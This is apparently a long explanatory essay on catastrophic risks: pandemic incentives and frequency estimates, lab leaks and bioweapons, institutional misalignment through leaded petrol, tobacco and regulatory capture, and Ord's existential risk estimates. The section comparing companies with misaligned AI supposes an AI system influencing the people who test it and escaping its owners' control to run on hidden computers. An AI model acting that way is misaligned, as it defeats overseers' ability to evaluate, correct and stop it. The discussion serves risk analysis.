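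Suppose reporting an outbreak promptly costs a country $2 billion in trade and tourism, and cuts the chance of a pandemic from 10% to 5%. If the pandemic would cost that country $10 billion and the world $1 trillion, the report is worth $0.5 billion to the country and $50 billion to the world. A government that considers only its own economy will wait and hope the outbreak dies out. Other countries could refund the $2 billion and still be far better off, but they have no standing arrangement for doing so.

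International rules require governments to notify WHO of a potential international emergency within 24 hours of identifying it, but governments face no penalty for failing to do so. Although doctors, journalists and foreign laboratories make outbreaks hard to hide for long, even a short delay matters because outbreaks are easiest to stop in the first few weeks.

### Paying for vaccines before anyone needs them

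Nobody buys a vaccine for a disease that doesn't exist yet, so a company that builds a spare vaccine factory pays for it immediately, may wait decades for a pandemic, and would then face pressure to keep its prices low. *Calculating the Costs and Benefits of Advance Preparations for Future Pandemics* (Glennerster, Snyder and Tan, 2023) cites an estimate that having the capacity for 1.5 billion courses of COVID-19 vaccine a year three months sooner would have been worth $1.3 trillion. Three months of production at that rate is 375 million courses, so each was worth almost $3,500 to the world, while rich countries typically paid tens of dollars for one.

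Glennerster and colleagues propose that governments pay for vaccine production capacity in advance. They estimate that $60 billion at the start and $5 billion a year afterwards would allow the world to produce enough vaccine for 70% of its people within six months of a new virus appearing. At their 4% discount rate, that is equivalent to spending $185 billion today. They put the output lost to COVID-19 by 2024 at $13.8 trillion, about 75 times as much. This figure excludes 7–13 million deaths and the $10–17 trillion that pupils may lose in future earnings because their schools closed.

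This comparison overstates the programme's value, because nobody knows when the next pandemic will come and vaccines would prevent only part of the harm. Allowing for both, Glennerster and colleagues estimate that the programme would leave the world more than $500 billion better off than waiting for a pandemic before investing. That is about 3% of the $17.8 trillion they expect future pandemics to cost, so the programme is well worth its price but would leave most of the danger in place.

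Developing vaccines in advance is cheaper than building factories. In *Scientists have estimated the cost of stopping 11 diseases*, Higgins reports that developing at least one vaccine against each of 11 diseases that could cause a pandemic would cost a minimum of $2.8–3.7 billion. SARS alone cost $54 billion according to Higgins and $30 billion according to Summers.

Countries can free-ride here too, because a country with its own factories leaves more of the emergency supply for everyone else. But Glennerster and colleagues calculate that the United States would gain $61 billion, or $183 per person, by preparing alone, and Brazil $15 billion, or $70 per person. So free-riding can't be the main reason rich countries haven't prepared on this scale. Politicians' short terms in office may matter more. If a severe pandemic has a 1% chance of starting each year, a government that builds the factories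 and lasts four years is certain to pay for them but has about a 4% chance of needing them.

### How often severe epidemics happen

Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021), in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, tried to estimate that yearly chance from records of 476 epidemics since 1600. They measured each epidemic's intensity as deaths per 1,000 people in the world per year. The influenza of 1918–20, which killed about 32 million people, had an intensity of 5.7.

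Severe epidemics are too rare for their modern frequency to be counted directly, so Marani and colleagues estimated it in two steps. First, they used 395 epidemics from before the end of 1945 to work out how much rarer severe epidemics are than mild ones. They left later epidemics out of this step because vaccines and drugs ended some of them early, which could have skewed the result. Then they used the number of epidemics of any size between 2000 and 2019 to estimate how often a new one starts today. The method assumes that the ratio of severe to mild epidemics hasn't changed.

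"Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics" estimates that an epidemic as intense as the 1918 influenza now has a 0.25% chance of happening each year, down from about 1.1% around 1918. The yearly chance of an epidemic as intense as COVID-19 is estimated at 1.7%. The paper also warns that new diseases could emerge three times as often in the coming decades as people disturb more animal habitats, which would roughly triple the chance of an extreme epidemic.

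The journal later published *Correction for Marani et al., Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (2023). Glennerster and colleagues, using the corrected work, give a lower figure of about 1% a year for an epidemic at least as intense as COVID-19. To a close approximation, their formula is

yearly probability = 0.35 × 0.38 × (1 + 125*i*)^(−0.71)

where *i* is the intensity. The 0.35 comes from the seven years out of the last twenty in the data that had a detectable epidemic, and the 0.38 is the share of epidemics that kill more than one person in a million per year. For the intensity of 1918, the formula gives about 0.13% a year.

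Madhav and colleagues instead simulated 100,000 versions of the coming year, with viruses jumping from animals to people and then spreading through a model of world travel, health care and government responses. They concluded that a pandemic with as many deaths as COVID-19 has a 2–3% chance of starting each year. The last column of the table assumes that each rate stays constant.

| Source | Event | Yearly probability | Probability over a century |
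|---|---|---|---|
| Marani and colleagues, before correction | Intensity of 1918 | 0.25% | 22% |
| Marani and colleagues, before correction | Intensity of COVID-19 | 1.7% | 82% |
| Formula from Glennerster and colleagues | Intensity of 1918 | 0.13% | 12% |
| Glennerster and colleagues | Intensity of COVID-19 | 1% | 61% |
| Madhav and colleagues | Death toll of COVID-19 | 2–3% | 86–95% |

The last two rows differ more than they appear to. Marani and colleagues calculated COVID-19's intensity from reported deaths, about 2.5 million a year, whereas Madhav and colleagues include unreported deaths and count 11–12 million over two years. At that higher intensity, the formula gives a probability of only about 0.5% a year. The historical method may underestimate the risk because it barely accounts for modern air travel, while the simulation depends on many assumptions that nobody can check against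 real pandemics. By either estimate, another pandemic like COVID-19 is more likely than not within a century or two.

### Why the worst cases dominate the average

In the records Marani and colleagues studied, severe epidemics become rarer only slowly as intensity rises. An epidemic ten times as intense as another is about five times as rare, so it adds about twice as much to average annual deaths. Weitzman made the same kind of argument about extreme warming, although deaths from disease can't exceed the number of people alive.

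The average therefore depends on how far the curve extends. Glennerster and colleagues cap the intensity at 17.8, which corresponds to 100 million deaths from the 1918 influenza, the highest estimate. The table shows the results of their formula for 8 billion people at various caps, counting any worse epidemic as if it stopped at the cap.

| Highest intensity allowed (deaths per 1,000 people a year) | Average deaths per year |
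|---|---|
| 0.33 (COVID-19, reported deaths) | 60,000 |
| 8.9 | 200,000 |
| 17.8 | 250,000 |
| 35.6 | 310,000 |
| 1,000 (everyone) | 860,000 |

Without the cap, about four-fifths of expected deaths come from epidemics worse than any in the records, which the formula predicts less than once in 1,700 years. But the curve can't be right for the most severe epidemics. It implies that an epidemic deadly enough to kill everyone occurs about once in 31,000 years, and at that rate humanity would have had only about a 1 in 600 chance of lasting 200,000 years.

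Madhav and colleagues simulated respiratory pandemics and estimated a much higher average of 2.5 million deaths a year, about a third of the deaths from air pollution. They warn that their figures are least certain for the largest pandemics, in which governments might respond far more forcefully than usual or society might collapse. They also show that a short record can understate the danger. When they added more recent outbreaks to data starting in 1970, both the average size and the size of the worst cases rose, either because outbreaks were getting worse or because a longer record was more likely to include a very bad one.

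*Natural Spillover Risk and Disease Outbreaks* criticises another estimate, of 3.3 million deaths a year, because the 1918 influenza alone raises it almost tenfold. Antibiotics didn't exist in 1918, and many victims died of bacterial infections that doctors could now treat. That is a good reason to distrust a precise average. But leaving 1918 out would mean assuming that nothing as bad can happen again.

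### Accidents, weapons programmes and lone attackers

Madhav and colleagues leave out outbreaks that people cause by accident or on purpose. A laboratory that studies dangerous viruses keeps the grants and the credit for its discoveries, but almost everyone an escaped virus could kill is outside the laboratory. Suppose a project has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of starting a pandemic that kills 10 million people. The expected toll is 1,000 deaths a year, yet the scientists will probably never start one in their careers. Laboratories also have a reason to keep quiet about small accidents, because they could lose funding if they report them.

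Pathogens sometimes escape from laboratories. In 1978 Janet Parker, a medical photographer in Birmingham, England, died of smallpox that investigators traced to a laboratory in her building. A strain of influenza that reappeared in 1977 was so similar to one from the 1950s that many scientists suspect it came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial. Whether COVID-19 began with an infected animal or a laboratory accident is still in dispute.

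States have less reason to want a contagious weapon than a nuclear one, because it could spread back and kill their own people. But a government might want one as a last resort, or because it believes a rival has one. Research on defences can look like weapons research from outside, which is one of the conditions under which Jervis expected the security dilemma to be worst. The Soviet Union ran a secret biological weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat.

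Very few individuals want to cause mass death, but those who do may not fear punishment. The danger depends heavily on how many people have the skills and equipment to start a pandemic. If 1,000 people had them and each had a one in a million chance of trying in any year, there would be an attempt about once in 1,000 years. With a million such people, there would be about one a year. This is the arithmetic of the unilateralist's curse, except that here the person who acts means to do harm. In 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States, and the FBI concluded that a scientist at an army laboratory had sent them. Anthrax doesn't normally spread from person to person, so that attack couldn't have become a pandemic.

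### A weapons ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, forbids its nearly 190 members to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. The Soviet Union was one of the first to join and expanded its programme anyway. The convention has no inspectors. Members spent years negotiating an inspection system, but in 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would fail to catch cheats and would expose military and commercial secrets. A country that suspects another of breaking the convention can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused may have a veto.

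Inspection would be harder than it is for nuclear weapons. Satellites can count missile silos, but much of the equipment for making biological weapons also has ordinary medical uses, and a weapons programme could fit inside a normal-looking building. Without inspections, a government could cheat with little to fear, so one that would give up these weapons if others did can't be sure that they have. Under the convention, countries that don't want such weapons still have a rule to cite, and a country that ran an open programme would damage its reputation, but the convention probably has the least effect on the governments that most want the weapons.

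### Why estimates for engineered pandemics differ so much

Ord estimates a 1 in 30 chance that engineered pandemics will cause an existential catastrophe this century, whereas superforecasters in a 2022 tournament put the chance that such pandemics will cause human extinction by 2100 at about 1 in 10,000. Part of the gap arises because Ord's estimate also includes existential catastrophes other than extinction.

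Most of it probably comes from the lack of evidence. Nobody has deliberately started a pandemic, so forecasters have to guess how many people could do it, how many of those would try, how often they would succeed and how many people would die. As with the estimates of soot from a nuclear war, the errors multiply, so a tenfold error in each of the four guesses could make the result wrong by a factor of 10,000. The number of deaths is especially hard to guess when forecasting extinction, because the disease would have to reach isolated communities and spread despite every attempt to contain it.

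Forecasters also disagree about how well past attacks predict future ones. Some expect few deaths because past attacks caused few, but others think the falling cost of biological tools makes the past a poor guide. More data would help, but governments keep their weapons programmes secret, and publishing a detailed account of how an attack might work could be dangerous. The estimates therefore can't establish how large the risk is, although both Ord and the superforecasters allow that it could be much higher than the natural risk of extinction.

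### How smallpox disappeared

Smallpox is the only human disease that countries have eliminated completely. It killed around 300 million people in the twentieth century. WHO began an intensified campaign in 1967, the last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977, and WHO declared the disease eradicated in 1980.

Every country where smallpox remained had to take part in the eradication campaign, because a single surviving outbreak could have spread the virus again. The incentives were unusually good because a country free of smallpox still had to vaccinate its people and check travellers for as long as the disease existed elsewhere. This cost the United States alone about $150 million a year, while the whole campaign cost about $300 million in total. Rich countries could therefore save money by paying for vaccination in poor ones, as in the weakest-link game. The Soviet Union donated more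 than a billion doses of vaccine, and American scientists helped to lead the campaign, even though the two governments were rivals.

Biology also made smallpox easier to eradicate. The virus infected only humans, its rash made cases easy to recognise, and the vaccine gave long-lasting protection. Health workers could therefore find each case and vaccinate the people nearby instead of vaccinating everyone. Polio, which often causes no symptoms, has survived a campaign that began in 1988. A new virus from an animal would be harder still to stop, since no vaccine would be ready and each country would want the first doses for itself.

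### The unfinished Pandemic Agreement

Governments tried to deal with that last problem after COVID-19. On 20 May 2025 the World Health Assembly, WHO's governing body, adopted a legally binding Pandemic Agreement. But the agreement left out an annex on how countries would share dangerous pathogens and the vaccines, tests and treatments that companies develop from them. Countries can't sign or ratify the agreement until they finish the annex, according to Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations*.

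Once a country has published a virus's genetic sequence, a company can use it to develop a vaccine and has no commercial reason to supply doses to a country that can't pay much. Indonesia stopped sharing bird flu samples for this reason in 2007. Poorer countries therefore want binding promises before they share, rather than having to trust that doses will follow. Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing* reports that richer countries want users to be able to access sequences anonymously, which would make such promises hard to enforce.

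The African countries propose a system in which countries or regions keep control of pathogens and their data. Manufacturers would have to accept conditions on how they use the data and sign a contract with WHO to share the benefits (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*). African negotiators rejected what they called "access by design and benefit by convenience". Some negotiators reply that companies may get the sequences elsewhere. Contracts could also delay research when days matter, but so could countries that refuse to share because they expect nothing in return. Governments solved a similar problem for influenza in 2011 by agreeing that manufacturers would contribute money and set aside some of their products, so quick access to pathogens is compatible with sharing the benefits.

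Eight rounds of talks failed to produce an annex to WHO's Pandemic Agreement. The ninth ended on 13 November 2026 with what the Brazilian co-chair called significant progress, and negotiators planned three more sessions between January and March, according to Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies*. They hope to have the annex ready for the World Health Assembly in May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). Sixty countries would then have to ratify the agreement before it took effect. The United States, home to many of the largest vaccine makers, left WHO in January 2026.

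## When companies and governments are rewarded for causing harm

The Pandemic Agreement is slow to finish because so many governments have to accept it. But a single organisation can cause other disasters if it earns money, votes or promotions by doing something harmful. Institutional misalignment is a gap between what an organisation is rewarded for and the interests it is supposed to serve. An agreement between rivals won't close that gap if the organisation would act the same way without rivals.

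### Paying for what people can count

A homeowner who hires a builder wants a sound roof, while the builder wants to earn a living with as little trouble as possible. Economists call this a principal-agent problem: the interests of the homeowner (the principal) and the builder (the agent) differ, and the homeowner can't see everything the builder does. A badly laid roof may not leak until long after the builder has left. Shareholders have the same problem with managers, and voters have it with ministers.

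Paying for results is an imperfect remedy because some results are much easier to measure than others. For example, the manager of a chemical plant might spend each hour either on production, which adds £200 to profit, or on checking valves, which prevents an average of £300 in accident losses. The owners can measure production every week, but accidents are so rare that they can't tell a careful manager from a lucky one. If they pay a bonus of 10% of the profit from production, the manager earns an extra £20 for an hour of production and nothing extra for an hour on valves. The manager therefore has an incentive to neglect the valves, and a bigger bonus strengthens it. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that an employer may do better to pay a fixed salary in such cases, because it removes this incentive.

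Managers at the American bank Wells Fargo wanted loyal customers, so they set targets for the number of accounts. Staff opened as many as two million accounts without customers' permission, and regulators and prosecutors fined the bank $185 million in 2016.

A government can make the same mistake with far worse results. During China's Great Leap Forward, which began in 1958, local officials could advance their careers by exaggerating harvests and risked punishment for reporting them honestly. The state based its share of the grain on the reported harvests, which left many villages with too little to eat. The false reports weren't the only cause of the famine, but they made it much worse. The famine killed roughly 30 million people, though estimates vary widely. That was about 1% of humanity, a share comparable to the lower estimates for the 1918 influenza.

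### When a company can't pay for the harm it risks

Courts can discourage a company from harming others by making it pay for the damage, but they can't take more than the company has. Under limited liability, its shareholders normally lose only what they invested. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, worked out how having too little to pay for the damage changes behaviour. Someone with $30,000 has no more reason to fear causing $100,000 of damage than causing $30,000, because paying for either would take everything they have.

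The effect is much larger when the harm is catastrophic. For example, a company worth $10 billion might consider a project that would earn $1 billion but has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of harm.

| | For the company | For everyone, including the company |
|---|---|---|
| Profit from the project | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Loss if the disaster happens | $10 billion | $1,000 billion |
| Expected loss (1% of that) | $0.1 billion | $10 billion |
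| Expected result | gain of $0.9 billion | loss of $9 billion |

The company also has too little reason to make the project safer. A safety system that halved the chance of disaster would prevent $5 billion of expected harm but save the company only $50 million. If the system costs $80 million, a company that considers only its own money won't buy it.

Shavell found that a negligence rule can help with this. Under that rule, a company owes nothing if it took proper care, whereas the figures above assume strict liability, under which it owes damages for any harm it causes. If a court would count the safety system as proper care, buying it removes the company's entire expected loss of $100 million, so the system is worth paying $80 million for. But the company would still go ahead with the project, and the remaining $5 billion of expected harm would fall on other people.

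Governments could also make the company buy insurance. A policy covering the full $1 trillion would cost at least $10 billion, so the company would drop the project. It would never buy such a policy by choice, since 99% of the premium would cover losses it could not pay anyway. However, no insurer could pay $1 trillion, and if the insurer can't see how careful the company is, a fully insured company may take less care than before because it no longer risks its own assets.

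Another option is to bar companies from a dangerous activity unless they have enough assets to pay for an accident. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that such a rule can exclude some companies that ought to take part. A small chemical company, for example, might be able to pay for the average harm it causes but not for its worst possible accident. Safety regulation avoids the problem of limited assets because it applies before an accident happens, but regulators have to know which precautions to require. The threat of prison can also influence managers who have little money to lose.

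Even unlimited liability may not make a company pay for all the harm it causes. Japanese law put no limit on what the power company TEPCO owed for the 2011 accident at its Fukushima nuclear plant. The government later estimated the cost at more than 20 trillion yen, or nearly $190 billion at the time. TEPCO could not pay that much, and the state took control of the company in 2012.

Managers may be more careful than these calculations imply, because they also care about their reputations and their lives, or less careful, because a manager who leaves after a few years will probably collect every bonus before any disaster happens. Liability gives the least protection against the worst outcomes, since a company would pay nothing after a disaster that destroyed the courts.

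### What the makers of leaded petrol knew

In December 1921, researchers at General Motors (GM) found that adding a few grams of tetraethyl lead to each gallon of petrol stopped engines from "knocking", a fault that limited their power. Doctors already knew that lead was poisonous. *Ethyl* (Kovarik, 2005) describes warnings that reached GM before leaded petrol went on sale, including one from a chemist who had worked with the compound and called it "a creeping and malicious poison". When the US Public Health Service asked about the danger, Thomas Midgley, who led the research, replied that GM had considered it very seriously but had no experimental data.

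Leaded petrol went on sale in February 1923. Midgley estimated that it could capture 20% of the market and earn about $36 million a year. GM then formed the Ethyl Corporation with Standard Oil of New Jersey, and the chemical company DuPont, which owned part of GM, made much of the lead additive. In October 1924 workers at a Standard Oil refinery in New Jersey began to hallucinate and became violent, and five died within a week. A supervisor told reporters that the men "probably went insane because they worked too hard". Midgley washed his hands in the additive at a press conference to show that it was safe.

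New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey banned sales of leaded petrol, and the Public Health Service called a conference in May 1925. A month earlier, the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson had predicted that leaded petrol would be "in nearly universal use before the public and the government awakens to the situation", according to *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century*. At the conference, Standard Oil's Frank Howard called the additive a gift from heaven, and the companies argued that there was no substitute. But Midgley had written in 1922 that alcohol and benzene were already known to reduce knocking, and some companies were selling fuels that used them.

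Historians disagree about whether cars could have developed as they did without leaded petrol. Rosner and Markowitz (1985), in *'Gift of God'*, found that the dangers of lead were well known in the 1920s and that companies' allies pressed officials and scientists to play them down. Kovarik criticises them for later accepting that lead was necessary. He shows convincingly that the companies knew of alternatives, but it is harder to tell whether these could have supplied the whole country as cheaply, since a penny's worth of lead treated a gallon of petrol.

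### Who paid for the science

The Public Health Service appointed six medical experts, who studied workers at garages and filling stations for a few months. In January 1926 they reported "no good grounds" for a ban on leaded gasoline, but warned that wider use might cause harm their short study had missed, and asked for the research to continue. The government didn't continue it, and the lead industry was the main funder of research on lead and health for the next 40 years.

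Much of that money went to Robert Kehoe, who directed a laboratory at the University of Cincinnati and was Ethyl's medical director. Kehoe taught that lead in the body was natural and was harmless below a threshold, which he set at 80 micrograms per decilitre of blood for adults. Doctors used his threshold to diagnose lead poisoning until 1980.

The geochemist Clair Patterson challenged this view almost by accident. While measuring lead in meteorites to work out the age of the Earth, he found that modern lead contaminated everything in his laboratory. In 1965 he reported that the air of the northern hemisphere held about 1,000 times the natural amount of lead. Kehoe reviewed the paper before publication and recommended printing it so that others could demolish it. Patterson lost research funding and nearly lost his job, according to Kovarik.

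The government restricted lead only after Congress and President Nixon created environmental laws and an Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) in 1970. Two young EPA officials drafted the first health-based limits, which took effect in 1976 after a long court battle. *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation* (Bridbord and Hanson, 2009) describes how a lobbyist offered one of them a much better-paid job while they were working on the rule. The industry warned that up to 50 refineries might not survive the change, but only one small, old refinery closed, supposedly because of the rule.

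Limits on other pollutants also helped, by coincidence. New cars needed catalytic converters to meet them, and lead ruins catalytic converters. GM, which had sold its share of Ethyl in 1962, now had a commercial reason to want unleaded petrol. So leaded petrol began to disappear partly because the rewards had changed and partly because the evidence had improved.

### What the lead did

Between 1976 and 1980, nearly 80% of American children aged six months to five years had more than 10 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood, according to *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century*. US officials now take action at 3.5 micrograms. By 1999–2002, the share of young children above 10 micrograms had fallen by 98%. Lead in petrol, paint and food all fell, but Bridbord and Hanson report that in studies on six continents, blood lead closely followed the decline of lead in petrol.

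Kehoe's threshold was badly wrong. *Lead exposure from general aviation emissions in the UK* cites a study of young children that estimated a loss of 7.4 IQ points as blood lead rose from 0 to 10, but only a further 2.5 points between 10 and 30, so the first small amounts did the most damage. *Childhood Lead‐Exposure Prevention Through Predictive Mapping of At‐Risk Housing Nationwide* reports an estimate by McFarland and colleagues that living Americans had lost about 824 million IQ points to leaded petrol, or about 2.6 points each. Most families would not notice a loss that small, but it is huge across a whole country.

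Such small effects were hard to find while the petrol was on sale, because scientists needed unexposed children for comparison and there were hardly any. This partly excuses the officials who saw no proof of harm. It excuses the companies less, because they had sold a known poison without testing it and then paid for most of the research.

Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in July 2021. UNEP's *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021) says the phase-out will prevent more than 1.2 million early deaths and save $2.45 trillion a year. These figures come from models and are much less certain than the blood-lead measurements. Some small aircraft still burn leaded fuel.

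The companies faced competitive pressure. DuPont's president wrote in 1923 that every day saved was a day's advantage over possible competitors. But preventing the harm didn't require a treaty between rivals, because one group of partners introduced the product and could have chosen another additive.

### Cigarettes and Exxon's climate forecasts

By 1950 British and American studies had linked smoking to lung cancer. The heads of the main American cigarette companies met in New York in December 1953 and agreed on a joint response. The following month they announced in hundreds of newspapers that they would pay for research into smoking and health, and insisted that their products were not harmful. A 1969 internal memo from one company described doubt as the company's product. In 2006 a US federal judge ruled that the companies had conspired for decades to deceive the public. Tobacco still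 kills more than 7 million people a year, according to the WHO.

Exxon studied climate change from the late 1970s. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023), Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Naomi Oreskes compared forecasts the company's scientists made between 1977 and 2003 with the warming that followed. Depending on the method, 63–83% of the forecasts were accurate. On average they predicted 0.2°C of warming per decade, close to what happened. In public, the company emphasised how uncertain the science was. ExxonMobil denies that it misled anyone.

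Exxon had much less control over the evidence than Ethyl did. Government and university scientists were publishing similar forecasts, and Exxon's own scientists published some of theirs. Secrecy therefore can't explain why climate policy has been weak for so long. Exxon's public campaign better fits the view that those who lose from climate policy have used their political power to delay it.

### Regulators who help the companies they regulate

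The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often obtain regulation for their own benefit. Regulatory capture occurs when an agency comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. Stigler noted that the board regulating American airlines had not allowed any new major airline to start since the board was created in 1938. This protected existing airlines from competition.

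Regulatory capture is itself a free-riding problem. A rule might cost each of 300 million citizens $1 a year and bring five companies $60 million each. No citizen will spend a day at a public hearing to save $1, but each company can afford a team of lawyers. The companies also have most of the technical knowledge and can offer jobs to officials who understand the rules.

Companies can capture an agency without bribing it. In the 1920s, the US Bureau of Mines tested leaded petrol on animals under a contract that let GM control the release of the results. In New Zealand in the 1980s, Ethyl's British counterpart, Octel, cultivated officials at the Ministry of Energy. Octel's chief medical officer asked one of them for advice about the mood in the ministry, according to *Lessons from the removal of lead from gasoline*. Officials who regularly talk to a helpful company but never meet the children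 breathing lead may start to see the problem as the company does.

But Stigler's theory would not have predicted the EPA's success against the lead industry, or the abolition of the airline board in the 1980s. Several conditions that make capture harder applied to the EPA. It was new, had a clear legal duty to protect health and could draw on research that the industry hadn't funded, and an environmental group took it to court to force a decision.

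### Why preventing a disaster wins few votes

Politicians answer to voters as well as to industries, and voters may reward disaster relief more than preparation. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared disaster spending in some 3,000 American counties with presidential election results from 1988 to 2004. The president's party gained votes where the government had spent more on relief after a disaster, but spending on preparation, such as flood defences, had no detectable effect on votes.

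Healy and Malhotra (2009) estimated that a dollar spent on disaster preparation prevents about $15 of damage, and that about $27,000 of disaster relief wins one additional vote. A president with $27 million to spend could therefore gain about 1,000 votes by sending relief, or prevent about $400 million of damage and gain none. The US government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief between 1985 and 2004, and $195 million a year on preparation.

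These are averages, so the next flood defence might be worth less than the last. Voters rewarded relief only when it went directly to individuals, such as compensation for a farmer's lost crops. Like preparation, clearing debris for a whole town won no votes. Most preparation is a public good, and each voter receives only a small, nearly invisible share of it.

*The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) disputes the idea that voters don't care about prevention. In large American surveys, most people wanted more prevention even if it meant higher taxes or less disaster relief, and they preferred candidates who supported it. Ballot measures on prevention were also as likely to pass as those on other issues. The ballot results are stronger evidence than the answers about imaginary candidates, which don't show what people do in a real election, where prevention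 competes with every other issue.

Both findings can be true. People may want flood defences but never learn who paid for them, because prevented floods don't make the news. Gilens and colleagues also cite evidence that state legislators wrongly think their voters care more about relief than prevention. If so, publicizing prevention could improve politicians' incentives without changing anyone's values. The same ignorance among voters would weaken the reward for preparing for a pandemic.

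### Are companies a good model for misaligned AI?

Some writers see companies as an early form of the problem that worries AI researchers. The novelist Charlie Stross compared them in a 2017 talk to very old, very slow AIs. On this view, a company pursues profit much as a badly designed AI system would pursue its goal, ignoring any harm that doesn't affect its profit.

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) makes the comparison more carefully. Developers often train an AI system with a reward function, a formula that scores its behaviour, and the formula usually leaves out some of what people want. Contracts have the same defect, because nobody can list every situation in advance. A contract may pay a removal worker for each box delivered and say nothing about the vase in the hallway. The worker still walks around the vase, because courts, customs and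 ordinary decency fill the gaps in the contract. An AI system that receives points only for boxes has no such reason to avoid the vase. The paper proposes research on how AI systems could learn to fill these gaps as people do.

The comparison illustrates how great harm can occur without anyone wanting it, and how a better target may be hard to write down even when everyone can see that the present one is wrong. The lead industry also shows that an organisation can protect its rewards by influencing the people who check its work. A capable AI system might do the same to the people who test it.

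But a company is made up of people, who have their own values and can disobey. Henderson refused to study leaded petrol for GM because he would not have been free enough to investigate it properly. DuPont engineers reported that the safety precautions at Standard Oil's refinery were "grossly inadequate". Employees also need clean air and need their customers to stay alive, so very few would knowingly help to cause human extinction. An AI system would not automatically have any of these limits.

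Companies also act at human speed. Leaded petrol spread over years, and the authorities had decades to correct their mistake, though they used that time badly. Software can act in seconds and run in thousands of copies. A court can also dissolve a company, freeze its accounts or imprison its directors, but an AI system that escaped its owners' control might keep running on computers no court could find.

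In other ways AI may be easier to control. Developers can test a system thousands of times in identical conditions, inspect its internal workings and retrain it, none of which shareholders can do to a chief executive. The history of companies therefore doesn't show how likely a misaligned AI system is to cause a catastrophe. Much of what kept misaligned companies in check was their dependence on people, so the fact that humanity has survived them for centuries isn't reassuring.

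## Putting the dangers on one scale, with AI among them

We can't use the history of companies to estimate how likely AI is to cause a global catastrophe. We can't use AI's own record either, because no AI system has killed close to 10% of humanity. Comparing AI with nuclear war or pandemics therefore means estimating AI's risk largely by judgement. Several groups have made such estimates, and they disagree about the size of each danger and sometimes about which is larger.

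### Ord's estimates

The best-known list is in *The Precipice*, where Ord gave his personal estimate of the chance that each danger would cause an existential catastrophe within 100 years. In his list, "unaligned AI" means AI with goals that conflict with people's.

| Danger | Ord's estimate | As a percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 0.0000001% |
| Asteroid or comet | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0001% |
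| Supervolcano | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% |
| Natural pandemic | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Other human-caused dangers, such as permanent tyranny | 1 in 50 | 2% |
| Engineered pandemic | 1 in 30 | 3.3% |
| Unforeseen human-caused dangers | 1 in 30 | 3.3% |
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | 10% |
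| All dangers | 1 in 6 | 16.7% |

Ord thought AI had about an even chance of outperforming people at almost every task this century, so his 1 in 10 estimate for AI implies a 1 in 5 chance of disaster if it does. His estimates also allow for the efforts he expects people to make to reduce the risks. If humanity carried on as before, he would have put the total risk at about 1 in 3.

Toby Ord warned that each of his existential risk estimates could easily be three times too high or too low. The risk would then be 3–30% for AI and 1–10% for engineered pandemics, so engineered pandemics could be the greater risk. Nuclear war, at 0.03–0.3%, would remain below both. The forum post *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* adds that readers may anchor too strongly on his numbers.

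To find the baseline without AI, suppose the dangers are independent. The chance of escaping all of them is then the product of the chances of escaping each one, and the risk is the remainder:

1 − (29/30 × 29/30 × 49/50 × 0.999³ × 0.9999²) ≈ 8.7%

The asteroid and stellar explosion risks are too small to affect the result. Including AI raises it to about 18%, close to Ord's estimate of one in six.

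Engineered pandemics account for 37% of the 8.7% total, and the "unforeseen" and "other" rows for 59%. Nuclear war and climate change together account for only about 2% of it, so removing both would lower the total to 8.5%. Someone who uses Ord's figures to argue that the world is already dangerous without AI is therefore relying mainly on his judgement about future technology, including some that nobody has thought of yet.

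Critics think several of these estimates are too high. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites the philosopher David Thorstad's objections to the figures for climate change and engineered pandemics. Fodor (2020), in *Critical review of The Precipice*, disputes the figures for engineered pandemics and AI, and points out that Ord's main thesis, that humanity is passing through an unusually dangerous period, depends on them. Replacing the 1 in 30 estimate for engineered pandemics with the superforecasters' 1 in 10,000 lowers the baseline without AI from 8.7% to 5.6%. Nearly all of the remaining risk comes from unforeseen and other dangers.

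Ord (2024) has since reviewed four of the dangers in *The Precipice revisited*, but without publishing a new table. He judged that the risk from climate change had fallen, because countries had made progress on emissions and extreme warming looked less likely. He thought the risk of nuclear war had risen after Russia invaded Ukraine. For pandemics, he weighed the weaknesses that COVID-19 exposed against faster vaccine development. His total would not change much unless his estimates for AI or engineered pandemics changed, since doubling the risk from nuclear war adds only 0.1 percentage points.

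### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Ord made his estimates alone, but from June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people to estimate many of the same risks and to try to change one another's minds. The group included 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, and most of the experts specialized in a particular danger. Participants first made forecasts on their own, then discussed them in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. The teams then merged, and each merged team read another team's arguments before its members made their final forecasts.

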